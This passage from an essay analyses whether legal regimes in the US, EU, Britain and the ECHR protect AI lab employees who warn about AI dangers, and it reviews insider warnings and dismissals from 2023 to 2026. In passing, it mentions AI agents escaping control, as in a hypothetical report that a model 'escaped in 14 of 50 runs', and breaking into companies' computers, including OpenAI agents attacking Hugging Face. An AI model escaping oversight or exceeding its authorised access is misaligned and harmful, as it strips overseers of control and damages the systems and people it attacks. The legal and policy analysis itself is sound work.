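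Protection also imposes little burden. Bullock and Arnold point out that a law like Grassley's only requires a company to refrain from punishing people who give information to the right officials. It does not block releases or require paperwork. If a warning is mistaken, officials lose some time. Ganz and Koch go further and argue that the law should cover every kind of pathway to disaster, instead of listing a few as California did. They cite a finding that whistleblowers uncover 40 per cent of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5 per cent for internal audits. That is good evidence that insiders notice problems, but fraud has usually happened by the time someone reports it, so the finding shows little about how well insiders forecast.

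Specific reports are easier for officials to act on. An official who learns that Larch escaped in 14 of 50 runs can demand the records and call the company before the release date, but an expert's estimate of a 10 per cent risk of extinction gives the official nothing to inspect. LawAI doubts that California's attorney general has a clear mandate to intervene where nobody has broken the law, even with a good report.

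A very loose standard would also protect almost everyone. If Hubinger and Marks are right about their colleagues, a large part of Anthropic's staff could sincerely say that AI might kill all humans. Any of them could tell a supervisor this and, if the company later fired them for poor work, argue that the warning had contributed to the firing. Bullock and Arnold add that companies have a legitimate interest in their trade secrets, and that too broad a law could let disgruntled employees take those secrets without being punished. They accept that, "for better or worse", Grassley's bill will probably not protect fears of "highly speculative future harms".

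Multiplying probability by harm would not solve the problem, because extinction would kill so many people that the probability would hardly matter. With 8 billion lives at stake, a one in 160 million chance of extinction would produce an expected 50 deaths, roughly the number in SB 53's threshold. Nobody can reliably tell a risk that small from no risk at all, so a law that used this calculation would cover almost every sincere warning about extinction.

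The better compromise is for courts to ask the employee to identify a system, a test, a missing safeguard or a decision and explain how it could lead to disaster, but to accept a lower probability and a later date where the harm would be enormous and irreversible. The nuclear transport case points in this direction, since the employee there described how an accident could happen, although none had. Legislators can also write probability into a law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have outside assessors weigh the "probability and magnitude" of both a model's benefits and its catastrophic risks.

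Under that approach, Hubinger's post would still contain too little detail, but he could turn it into a strong disclosure without becoming more certain about the future or giving a probability. He could write to California's attorney general and identify the next model that Anthropic intends to train, the date training will begin, and the alignment tests that the company does not yet know how to perform.

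## Whether a warning made to the public is protected

Federal law covered Teresa Chambers's warning about the parkway, even though she gave it to a newspaper, because she worked for the government. Private employees who go public get much less protection. An AI researcher with excellent grounds for believing in a specific danger could still lose all protection by posting the warning on X instead of emailing it to a regulator.

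*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) divides the recipients of a warning into three levels: the employer, the government, and the public, including the press. SB 53 and Grassley's bill, like most American whistleblower laws, cover only warnings to the first two.

### Why American law mostly leaves out the press

In 2007 Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann were auditing the computer controls behind Boeing's financial reports. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law against corporate fraud, required the company to assess those controls every year. Both men complained repeatedly to managers about pressure to rate the controls "effective" and about how much authority outside contractors had. Neumann then gave an interview to a Seattle newspaper, and Tides sent one of its reporters internal emails and documents. Before the story appeared, Boeing realised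 that employees were probably leaking and ordered an investigation that monitored the two men's computers and email. The newspaper then reported that Boeing could not prove its systems were safe from fraud, and about ten weeks later the company dismissed both men.

In *Nicholas Tides, et al v. The Boeing Company* (Silverman, 2011), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against auditors who had sued under Sarbanes-Oxley after giving information to a newspaper. The Act protects reports to federal regulators and law enforcement, to Congress, and to a supervisor or colleague with power to deal with the problem. The auditors argued that a newspaper story may eventually "cause information to be provided" to Congress or a regulator. The court replied that on this reading almost any disclosure to anyone would qualify. It concluded that Congress had meant to protect reports to people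 with the authority or capacity to act on them.

That is close to the last element in Near and Miceli's definition of whistleblowing, a recipient who may be able to act. But the court was much stricter than Near and Miceli, who would probably have counted the newspaper as such a recipient.

The court contrasted Sarbanes-Oxley with the law that protected Chambers, which covers "any disclosure" by a federal employee unless a statute or a secrecy order forbids it. Ganz and Koch call protection for public disclosure "unprecedented in the US", which is too strong given the federal employee law but accurate enough for most private employees. They want AI laws to protect disclosures to the public at least where there is an imminent and material danger to health and safety. In the report they wrote with Wilson a year earlier, the requirements for an ideal law covered only internal reports and reports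 to the government.

Sarbanes-Oxley applies to publicly traded companies, so it didn't cover Anthropic in September. Once the company's shares are trading, the Act will protect staff who report suspected fraud on shareholders, but under *Tides* it won't protect reports made on X.

### Digital Realty and the duty to tell the SEC

Even a warning made to the employer is sometimes unprotected. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty Trust, told senior managers that his supervisor had removed some internal controls, and the company fired him. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Vanatko (2018), in *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections*, explains that an employee would prefer this act to Sarbanes-Oxley because it allows more time to sue, lets the employee go straight to a federal court, and awards double the lost pay.

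In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Somers. Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives the SEC information about a breach of securities law, and Somers had told only his own company. Courthouse News quotes Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as saying that courts may not dispense with the condition "tell the SEC". Somers was therefore not a whistleblower under the statute, though most people would call him one. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks were not whistleblowers under it either, unless one of them also wrote to the SEC.

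The decision makes it risky for employees to report inside their company first, as about 80 per cent of the people who received SEC awards in 2016 had done. If the company fires them before they go to the SEC, Dodd-Frank does not protect them, even if they intended to go. Once they have reported to the SEC, the Act also covers retaliation for the internal report.

Sending the SEC a copy of a warning would not protect an employee from being fired for posting it on X. Tides and Neumann, two Boeing employees, had already complained to their managers, which Sarbanes-Oxley protects. But Boeing's dismissal letters cited their contacts with the press, and the courts let the dismissals stand.

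### Free speech and labour law in the United States

The First Amendment protects speech only against government action. Anthropic is a private company, so Marks would have had no constitutional claim against it if it had dismissed him for his thread.

A government scientist who gave the same warning might be protected. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the Supreme Court held that a school board could not dismiss a teacher for a letter to a newspaper about school funding. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), it added that public employees have this protection only when they speak as citizens, not when speaking is part of their job. Making a statement "in a personal capacity" therefore has legal value for public employees, while for Marks it mainly distinguished his views from Anthropic's.

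A few states go further. Within limits, Connecticut lets private-sector employees sue employers who punish them for speech of the kind the First Amendment protects. California forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, and in 1979 its Supreme Court read "political" to include campaigning for a cause. An employee who called for a temporary ban on improving AI, as Coxon did, could argue that this law protects them. The company would answer that it objected to being attacked, not to the employee's politics. Marks would have a weaker case than Coxon because he mostly described what developers believe and why they carry on.

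The National Labor Relations Act protects some employees who speak out, including those without a union. It covers "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", so employees must be acting together, or trying to get others to join them, and they must be speaking about their interests as employees. They may take their concerns to the public. If four engineers jointly posted that 80-hour weeks before each release were exhausting them, the company could not normally punish them for it.

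The Act may not protect a warning about the product. In 1949 technicians at a North Carolina television station, who were in a contract dispute, handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes and didn't mention the dispute. The Supreme Court upheld their dismissal in 1953 because it saw the leaflets as disloyal. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, ruled against two nursing-home employees who had called a state hotline about the heat in the building. The board held that they had acted out of concern for the patients rather than for their fellow workers.

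Extinction would kill AI lab employees along with everyone else, so a lawyer could argue that warning about it counts as mutual protection. I don't expect that argument to persuade the board, since the danger has nothing to do with being an employee.

Coxon's last post comes closest to being protected by labour law, because it urged researchers at the labs to consider calling for different conditions before they train a superintelligent system. An attempt to start group action can count as concerted activity, and the terms on which people will do their work are arguably working conditions. Hubinger and Marks have a more basic problem, because both led teams and the Act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to direct or assign other employees' work.

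### The European Union's Whistleblower Directive

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects some disclosures to the public. It applies through the national laws that each member state had to pass, so it would help an Anthropic employee in Dublin but not one in San Francisco.

The employee's warning must first concern a *breach*, which the Directive defines as an act or omission that is unlawful under EU rules in certain areas, such as product safety, public health, data protection and network security, or that defeats the purpose of those rules. The second half of the definition covers clever avoidance. For example, if a rule applied to models above a certain size, a developer might split its records so that one large model looked like two small ones. Each record might be accurate, but the arrangement would defeat the purpose of the rule. The breach need not have happened yet if it is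 very likely to. The employee also needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and falls within the Directive.

The Directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months after that. It encourages employees to report internally first but lets them go straight to a public authority, which also has three months to respond, or six in justified cases.

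Article 15 then sets out when an employee may go public. One of these must be true:

- the employee reported to an authority, with or without an internal report first, and nobody took appropriate action in time;
- the employee has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for example because of an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage;
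- the employee has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because someone might destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the company.

The second condition requires a breach of EU law that may be a danger, and Coxon accused nobody of breaking EU law. Human extinction would be irreversible damage, but a lawful activity that risks it does not meet the condition.

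National law can be broader than the Directive, as Ireland's is. Irish law counts danger to anyone's health or safety as a wrongdoing even if no one has broken a rule, and it lets workers go public about an imminent or manifest danger. A Dublin employee with good evidence that a model is dangerous might therefore have a claim that a colleague in a country with only the EU minimum would lack.

### Breaches of the AI Act

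Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. It took effect on 2 August 2026, about five weeks before Coxon posted. Until then, an employee had to fit a concern about AI into an area the Directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection. In November 2025 the EU had opened a secure online tool for reports about AI, as Transformer reported at the time. For some months, therefore, people could submit reports under the AI Act without the full protection they now have.

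Article 87 matters to frontier labs because the AI Act imposes duties that directly concern danger. The developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act's preamble mentions the difficulty of controlling models that don't follow human intent. These duties have applied since August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaching them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of the duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. The proposal did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models or the start of Article 87, so it made little difference to staff at the frontier labs.

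An employee who knows that a company skipped a required evaluation or hid a serious incident can now report it as a breach. Marks' remarks about models that broke into real companies' computers could lead to such a report if he knew of an incident that a developer had failed to disclose to the EU. Hubinger's warning about a missing plan would be harder to report as a breach, because the plan concerns a superintelligence that no company has put on the European market.

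### British law on danger and wider disclosure

British law does not require a breach, so Marks would not have to tell a tribunal which law Anthropic had broken. Under section 43B of the Employment Rights Act 1996, workers can disclose information that they reasonably believe tends to show that "the health or safety of any individual" is likely to be endangered. They must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. The danger can be abroad. The disclosure would still need enough factual content to satisfy *Kilraine*.

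The conditions become stricter as the audience grows. A worker who tells the employer has to meet only the basic test. A worker who tells a *prescribed person*, such as the relevant regulator, must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true. Members of Parliament are prescribed persons too, so a worried researcher can fairly easily reach someone who can raise the matter in public.

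Section 43G adds conditions for a disclosure to anyone else. The worker must not be acting for personal gain, and going public must be reasonable in all the circumstances. One of three things must also be true: the worker has already raised the matter with the employer or a prescribed person, the worker reasonably expects punishment for doing so, or there is no prescribed person and the worker expects the employer to destroy the evidence. Coxon's thread mentions no earlier complaint, so he would probably have had to show that he reasonably expected punishment. That would be difficult because the company's head of alignment science publicly agreed with him the same night.

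Section 43H can also protect a public warning, even if the worker told no one else first, when the matter is "exceptionally serious". The requirements about truth, gain and reasonableness remain, and the tribunal has to consider in particular who received the disclosure. The tribunal would surely accept that human extinction is exceptionally serious, but it might still ask why the worker told the public when they could have told a minister or a regulator. The worker's best reply would be that slowing the AI race needs new laws and agreements between companies, which depend on public support.

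### How likely a danger has to be in Britain

In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), an appeal tribunal held that "likely" means probable, or more probable than not. Kraus, a consultant, had warned that a client's redundancy plans could break employment law, and the tribunal thought "could" was not enough. Hubinger's estimate of just over 10 per cent seems to fall well short of this standard.

In a 2009 disability case, the House of Lords read "likely" as "could well happen", and a lawyer could ask a tribunal to apply the same meaning in a whistleblowing case. A 10 per cent chance of extinction would arguably meet that definition.

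The other argument depends on the word "endangered", and seems to me the better one.

 

A drunk bus driver endangers the passengers even if the bus will probably arrive safely. On this reading, Hubinger would have to believe that people will probably be exposed to a serious risk, not that they will probably die. If Anthropic is likely to build a superintelligence that it can't reliably control, people are likely to be exposed to that risk, and the 10 per cent describes how serious it is. *Kraus* concerned a breach of a legal obligation, which either happens or doesn't, so it doesn't rule out this argument about danger.

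### The European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, hears claims against the 46 countries in the Council of Europe, including Britain. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression. Employees of private companies can rely on it indirectly, because a state may violate Article 10 if its courts fail to protect their freedom of expression. The European Court found such a violation in *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), after German courts upheld the dismissal of a Berlin nurse who had filed a criminal complaint about understaffing at the care home where she worked.

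The leading case is *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). Iacob Guja, head of the press office at Moldova's prosecution service, gave a newspaper two letters that suggested politicians were interfering with prosecutions, and lost his job. The court found in his favour and set out six criteria:

1. whether he had another effective way to raise the matter;
2. the public interest in the information;
3. whether the information was authentic;
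4. the harm that the disclosure did to the employer;
5. whether he acted in good faith;
6. how severe the punishment was.

Judges weigh these factors against one another, so strength on one can make up for weakness on another. Under Article 15 of the Directive, by contrast, a disclosure that reveals no breach fails before any weighing begins.

*Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) extended the approach to disclosures about lawful conduct. Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC and gave a journalist 16 documents, mostly tax returns, that showed how multinational companies legally arranged their taxes in Luxembourg. A Luxembourg court fined him €1,000, partly because the documents gave the public little new information. The Grand Chamber, the most senior panel of the European Court of Human Rights, decided by 12 votes to five that the conviction violated Article 10.

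It held that the public interest can cover illegal acts, legal but reprehensible acts, and information that contributes to a serious public controversy, though the case for disclosure generally weakens in that order. The information can concern a private company. A disclosure can still be protected after a debate has begun, because new details can add to it.

In *Halet*, the court accepted that the media were the only realistic alternative to reporting internally, because arranging taxes was PwC's ordinary, lawful business and complaining to PwC about it would have achieved nothing. This reasoning is especially relevant to AI labs such as Anthropic, whose ordinary business is building ever more capable models. Anthropic's leaders already know what their staff fear, so a researcher who objects to the business itself has nobody inside the company to inform.

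But Halet had documents that anyone could check. Coxon and Marks could give the court an honest account of what their colleagues believe, which it could test, but it would have no way to test their forecast. If a post reveals nothing confidential, judges can skip the whistleblower criteria and treat the case as an ordinary one about an employee's free speech. Parts of both threads might have a better chance of protection on that basis.

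### Marks' post under four systems

Marks's thread is a good test because he was a current employee who said he was writing on his own behalf. Suppose Anthropic had dismissed him for the thread, and he had worked wherever the law in question applies.

| System | Does the subject qualify? | Does a post on X qualify? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (California) | Probably not: he alleged no violation, and his job as a team leader probably puts him outside labour law | No: the whistleblower statutes for private employees discussed here cover reports to employers and officials | Not protected |
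| EU Directive | Probably not: he described a danger and some incidents, but no breach of EU law | Only under Article 15, which also requires a breach | Not protected, though Irish law might cover him |
| Britain | Arguably: danger is enough, but "likely" is disputed | Yes, if the danger is exceptionally serious and posting was reasonable | Uncertain, with a real chance of success |
| European Court of Human Rights | Yes: lawful conduct can be of public concern | Yes, if no other channel would have worked | Fairly good prospects, but only in a claim against a state whose own courts had failed him |

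Legal systems differ mainly over whether they can protect a warning about a danger when no law has been broken. In those that can, judges have some way to decide whether going public was reasonable. California's law matters most in practice because most of these researchers work there.

### When the speaker has already resigned

A company can still punish a former employee by giving a bad reference, withholding money or suing, and the laws differ on whether they cover this. British courts have held that former workers can bring claims over punishment that happens after they leave, and in *Onyango v Berkeley* (2013) an appeal tribunal accepted that a disclosure made after the job ended can qualify for protection. The EU Directive expressly includes people whose work has ended. American coverage is less consistent, because New York's law includes former employees while SB 53 is written for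 current ones.

Coxon needed such protection less than Marks did, since he had already given up his unvested shares by leaving. He could then criticise Anthropic without risking his salary, but leaving did not release him from confidentiality. OpenAI (2026) states in its current policy on raising concerns that its confidentiality agreements bar current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in protected disclosures.

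A trade secret is confidential information that gives a business an advantage over its competitors. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets an employee reveal one in confidence to a lawyer or a government official, but not to the press or the public, to report a suspected violation of law. Wilson and colleagues think that an AI company's safety methods could be trade secrets, while a finding that a model is dangerous may well not be. By that reasoning, Hubinger could say that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, but would take a much greater risk by publishing details of the methods that had failed.

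Contracts often cover far more than trade secrets. Boeing's policy covered all non-public information that the company owned, and presumed that all of it was confidential or valuable. A company with similar wording could object to Coxon's report of what executives say in private, even though the report would not help a rival build a better model. An employee whose disclosure meets the EU's conditions is not liable for breaking such a contract, and British law voids a contract to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure.

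A company can use a contract to keep a former employee quiet for a long time. Facebook used an arbitration clause to bar Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy, from promoting *Careless People*, her critical memoir. Transformer reported that on stage in London in late 2025, she sealed her lips and gestured to the other speaker whenever the conversation came near Facebook.

### What the companies' own policies promise

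OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) goes further than the law requires by covering "AI safety concerns" that involve no violation, such as gaps in alignment work or new risks from a model's capabilities. It bans retaliation against anyone who raises such a concern in good faith, and lets staff report to outside authorities, including Congress, without telling the company. Staff can also use an anonymous internal line. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, the non-profit that Koch founded, points out in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that this line appears to be open to all employees, not only those whose jobs concern critical safety risks, so a pretraining researcher could use it.

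OpenAI's process for safety concerns is weaker than its process for misconduct, and the company does not treat it as a formal investigation. The compliance team may conclude that a concern is about a business or policy decision that the right people have already considered, and close it. An employee who thought the company should not build superintelligence would very likely get that answer.

The main part of OpenAI's policy does not protect public statements, and it lists media leaks of confidential information as misconduct. Only the EU appendix discusses going public, and it summarises Article 15 of the Directive loosely. It suggests that an employee may qualify for protection after reporting "internally and/or to a competent authority" without result, but the Directive requires a report to an authority. Someone who complained only to OpenAI and then went to a newspaper could therefore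 have no protection under that condition. The appendix has no entry for Britain, although OpenAI has staff in London and British law has its own rules on wider disclosure.

Staff may not be able to enforce any of these promises in court. AIWI notes that most American technology workers are employed at will, and that an internal policy creates no legal rights unless the company clearly intends it to. It also cites research in which people who reported internally account for more than 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This shows that employees who follow the official route can still face retaliation, though it doesn't prove that internal reporting is more dangerous, because most whistleblowers start inside the company.

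Anthropic's published policy is narrower. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that it covers suspected breaches of the company's responsible scaling policy, and that other misconduct falls under policies Anthropic had not yet published. Reports go to the company's responsible scaling officer, or to its president if they concern that officer. Anthropic also commits to monitoring and reviewing how well the system works, which AIWI says no other frontier company had publicly done. Coxon's main objection would not have fitted this channel, since he did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its scaling policy.

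In July 2024 Anthropic renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements, according to *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), a review by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Anthropic's October 2024 scaling policy went further, promising not to use such clauses in ways that would discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. This stops the company from using a non-disparagement agreement against someone like Marks, but does not commit it to keep employing him.

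## Other employee warnings from 2023 to 2026

In thirteen cases since 2023, people at AI companies warned about the technology or lost their jobs in a dispute over safety. Several closely resemble Coxon's. Others involve documents, a regulator or a dismissal, none of which is part of Coxon's case. One of the thirteen is the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause. After his departure, a reporter revealed how OpenAI was using these clauses in severance agreements. Two months later, its rival Anthropic gave them up in its own agreements.

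### Four resignations

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, told the New York Times that he had left Google after about ten years. He had once thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but he no longer did. The newspaper implied that he had left to criticise Google. Hinton replied on Twitter that he had left to discuss the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, which he said had "acted very responsibly".

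The next day he told CNN that he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle". But he didn't accuse Google of anything or reveal anything about it. He knew about the danger from half a century of research, and a university professor with the same career could have given the same warning. That makes him an expert advocate, like Linus Pauling. He was effective, and at the end of the month TIME listed him with the three chief executives who had signed the extinction statement.

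Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI a year later was much less friendly. He and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led the Superalignment team, which sought ways to control AI far more capable than people, and they resigned almost together in May 2024. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work) that was "both safe and beneficial" (Fortune, 2024). Leike wrote in a post that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (quoted in a separate Fortune article, 2024). The two men had led the same team but gave the public opposite impressions of the company, so a single insider's judgement is weak evidence.

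Leike also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. This claim could be checked against OpenAI's records, because the company had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Several people who knew the team soon told Fortune that it had never received that share, and a group of senators asked OpenAI about the promise that summer. Altman replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI disbanded the team anyway, and Leike was working at Anthropic by the end of the month.

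Two more researchers resigned on Monday 9 February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, wrote in a public letter that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people at Anthropic to let their values govern their actions, but he didn't describe anything specific that anyone had done.

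Zoë Hitzig, an economist at OpenAI, left on the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT and explained why in the New York Times. She argued that a company paid by advertisers would be tempted to manipulate users with what they had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's stated rules but feared that later ones would not. Coxon reasoned similarly about Anthropic, where he had seen no compromise on safety but expected one.

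Hitzig's warning was not about extinction, and OpenAI had already announced the advertisements. But she objected to a specific practice at one company, and readers could follow each step of her argument. Sharma's letter contained almost no argument that readers could follow. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that week that the warnings had received little attention in the White House or Congress. Coxon's thread drew far more attention seven months later, although it was not much more specific than earlier warnings. By then, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and senior colleagues were willing to back him by name.

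### Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreements

Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. Few people outside the field noticed this judgement, but the document he refused to sign when he left caused the company much more trouble.

In May Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, described the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff. It barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. According to the passage that the programmer Willison quotes, anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Piper thought the shares were likely to be worth millions of dollars. Kokotajlo's were worth about $1.7 million,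 roughly 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement put at risk pay that departing employees had already earned, whereas an ordinary one offers them extra money for silence. Anyone who wanted to warn about the company's safety work therefore had to risk losing a large sum, and the public could not know how many people had stayed silent for that reason.

Altman responded within a day or so. In a statement reprinted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that the clause should never have existed and that he hadn't known about it. Piper then published company papers that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' shares and carried Altman's signature. Chief executives sign many documents, so the papers don't prove that he had read the clause, but they made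 his ignorance harder to excuse. Within days OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity and released former staff from their agreements, except where both sides had promised silence. Kokotajlo, who had risked his shares, did not have to give them up.

This episode has all four elements of whistleblowing. Former staff opposed a practice, documents proved it, many people thought it wrong, and the press could pressure the company to end it. Piper's documents showed that OpenAI had made it expensive to warn people, but they did not show that its AI posed the danger that had made Kokotajlo resign.

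### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Hinton and two other prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

Six of the thirteen signers withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign by name. Two years later, Hubinger and Marks used their names while working at Anthropic, so the September warnings may have depended on a freer culture there as well as on stronger feelings.

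The letter describes risks that range from deeper inequality to the loss of control of AI systems, "potentially resulting in human extinction". It then argues that companies know a great deal about these risks that they need not share, that their employees are among the few people who could hold them to account, and that confidentiality agreements stop employees from doing so. The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

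1. not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits;
2. to give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
3. to support open criticism, including in public, so long as staff protect trade secrets;
4. not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risk after other processes have failed.

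The fourth request goes furthest, because it would protect someone who broke a confidentiality agreement. The signatories limited it in a way that resembles De George's rule about internal channels. They accept that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once the company has one, but they think staff should remain free to go to the public until then.

They also argued that ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because these "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. This was accurate for private employees in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, but too broad as a general claim, since New York and Britain already protected some reports of danger when nobody had broken a law. Identifying this gap, which SB 53 and Grassley's bill later tried to close, is probably the letter's most lasting contribution.

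The letter disclosed little. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* called the signatories whistleblowers in its headline but complained that they "aren't offering many details". The signatories said that contracts prevented them from giving details, which would explain the omission, but readers still couldn't tell whether a given signatory was holding something back or had nothing more to tell.

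Kokotajlo did give the New York Times one detail for its article about the letter. He said that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India in 2022 with GPT-4, then an unreleased OpenAI model, before the two companies' joint safety board had approved it. Microsoft denied this and later admitted that it was true. The breach was small and harmed nobody, as far as anyone knows, but none of the September warnings produced a similarly specific disclosure that a company had to admit was true.

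Speaking out at OpenAI remained difficult. In the few months leading up to August 2024, about half of its safety-focused staff left. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people there who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what they could publish.

### The complaint to the SEC

One or more OpenAI insiders, whose names are not public, filed a formal complaint with the SEC in June 2024. Their representatives followed up on 1 July with a letter to the agency's chair, Gary Gensler. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements* describes the letter, which Grassley's office gave to reporters two weeks after it was sent.

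The complainants alleged that OpenAI had made staff sign employment and severance contracts that waived their federal rights to whistleblower compensation and required them to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024). An SEC rule forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible breach of securities law, and a contract can violate that rule even if the company never enforces the contract. The complainants wanted the SEC to inspect every such contract, fine OpenAI for each improper one, and make the company tell its staff that they were free to report.

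Unlike the public warnings, this complaint alleged a breach of an existing rule, relied on documents and went to an authority that could impose a penalty. The complainants also met the requirement in *Digital Realty* that Paul Somers had not met, which was to report to the SEC. They are the clearest whistleblowers among the OpenAI cases, both in law and in ordinary speech.

Their lawyer said that the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). OpenAI said its policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that he feared the agreements were still stifling protected disclosures to regulators. He introduced his AI whistleblower bill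 nine months later.

The complainants mentioned the risks of AI only as a reason for urgency. They could meet the legal test because they complained about contracts. The SEC would have had no rule to enforce in response to a complaint that AI might kill everyone.

### Dismissals with disputed reasons

Coxon, Hinton and Leike chose to leave. Companies dismissed three other employees, each of whom attributes the dismissal to a safety concern.

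Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team until OpenAI fired him in April 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* relays a report that the company dismissed him and his colleague Pavel Izmailov for leaking confidential information. It also describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever, who was involved in a failed attempt to remove Altman. Silicon UK noted that nobody had explained what the two had allegedly leaked.

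Aschenbrenner gave his own account on a podcast that June. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. After a serious security incident, he shared the memo with some board members, and the company gave him a warning. The alleged leak was a separate document about preparing for AGI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing what he thought was sensitive. He said the company told him that the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

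Outsiders can't determine why OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, and both accounts could be partly true. A company may have a genuine rule against sharing documents and enforce it more strictly against someone who has annoyed its managers. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI would have dismissed him anyway.

Aschenbrenner's story did lead to a disclosure. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about its technology. Executives had told the staff and the board but not the public. Aschenbrenner, who also had very large fears about superintelligence, had alluded to this specific security failure on the podcast before it became public.

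In a similar case in October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, and denied firing them for raising concerns. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives the researchers' side. Korbak's managers told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the evaluation group that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He answered that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

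OpenAI's statement responded to a letter to its safety oversight bodies that the three had published the day before. In the letter, they asked the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in and to preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes their warning that the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

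This case matters most for the law on who can receive a protected report. As safety researchers, all three probably counted as covered employees under SB 53. But METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company, so SB 53 might not protect them if they told METR something they hadn't told a manager or an official, even though METR may understand the danger better than any regulator. Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators the same access as employees would create many more such conversations.

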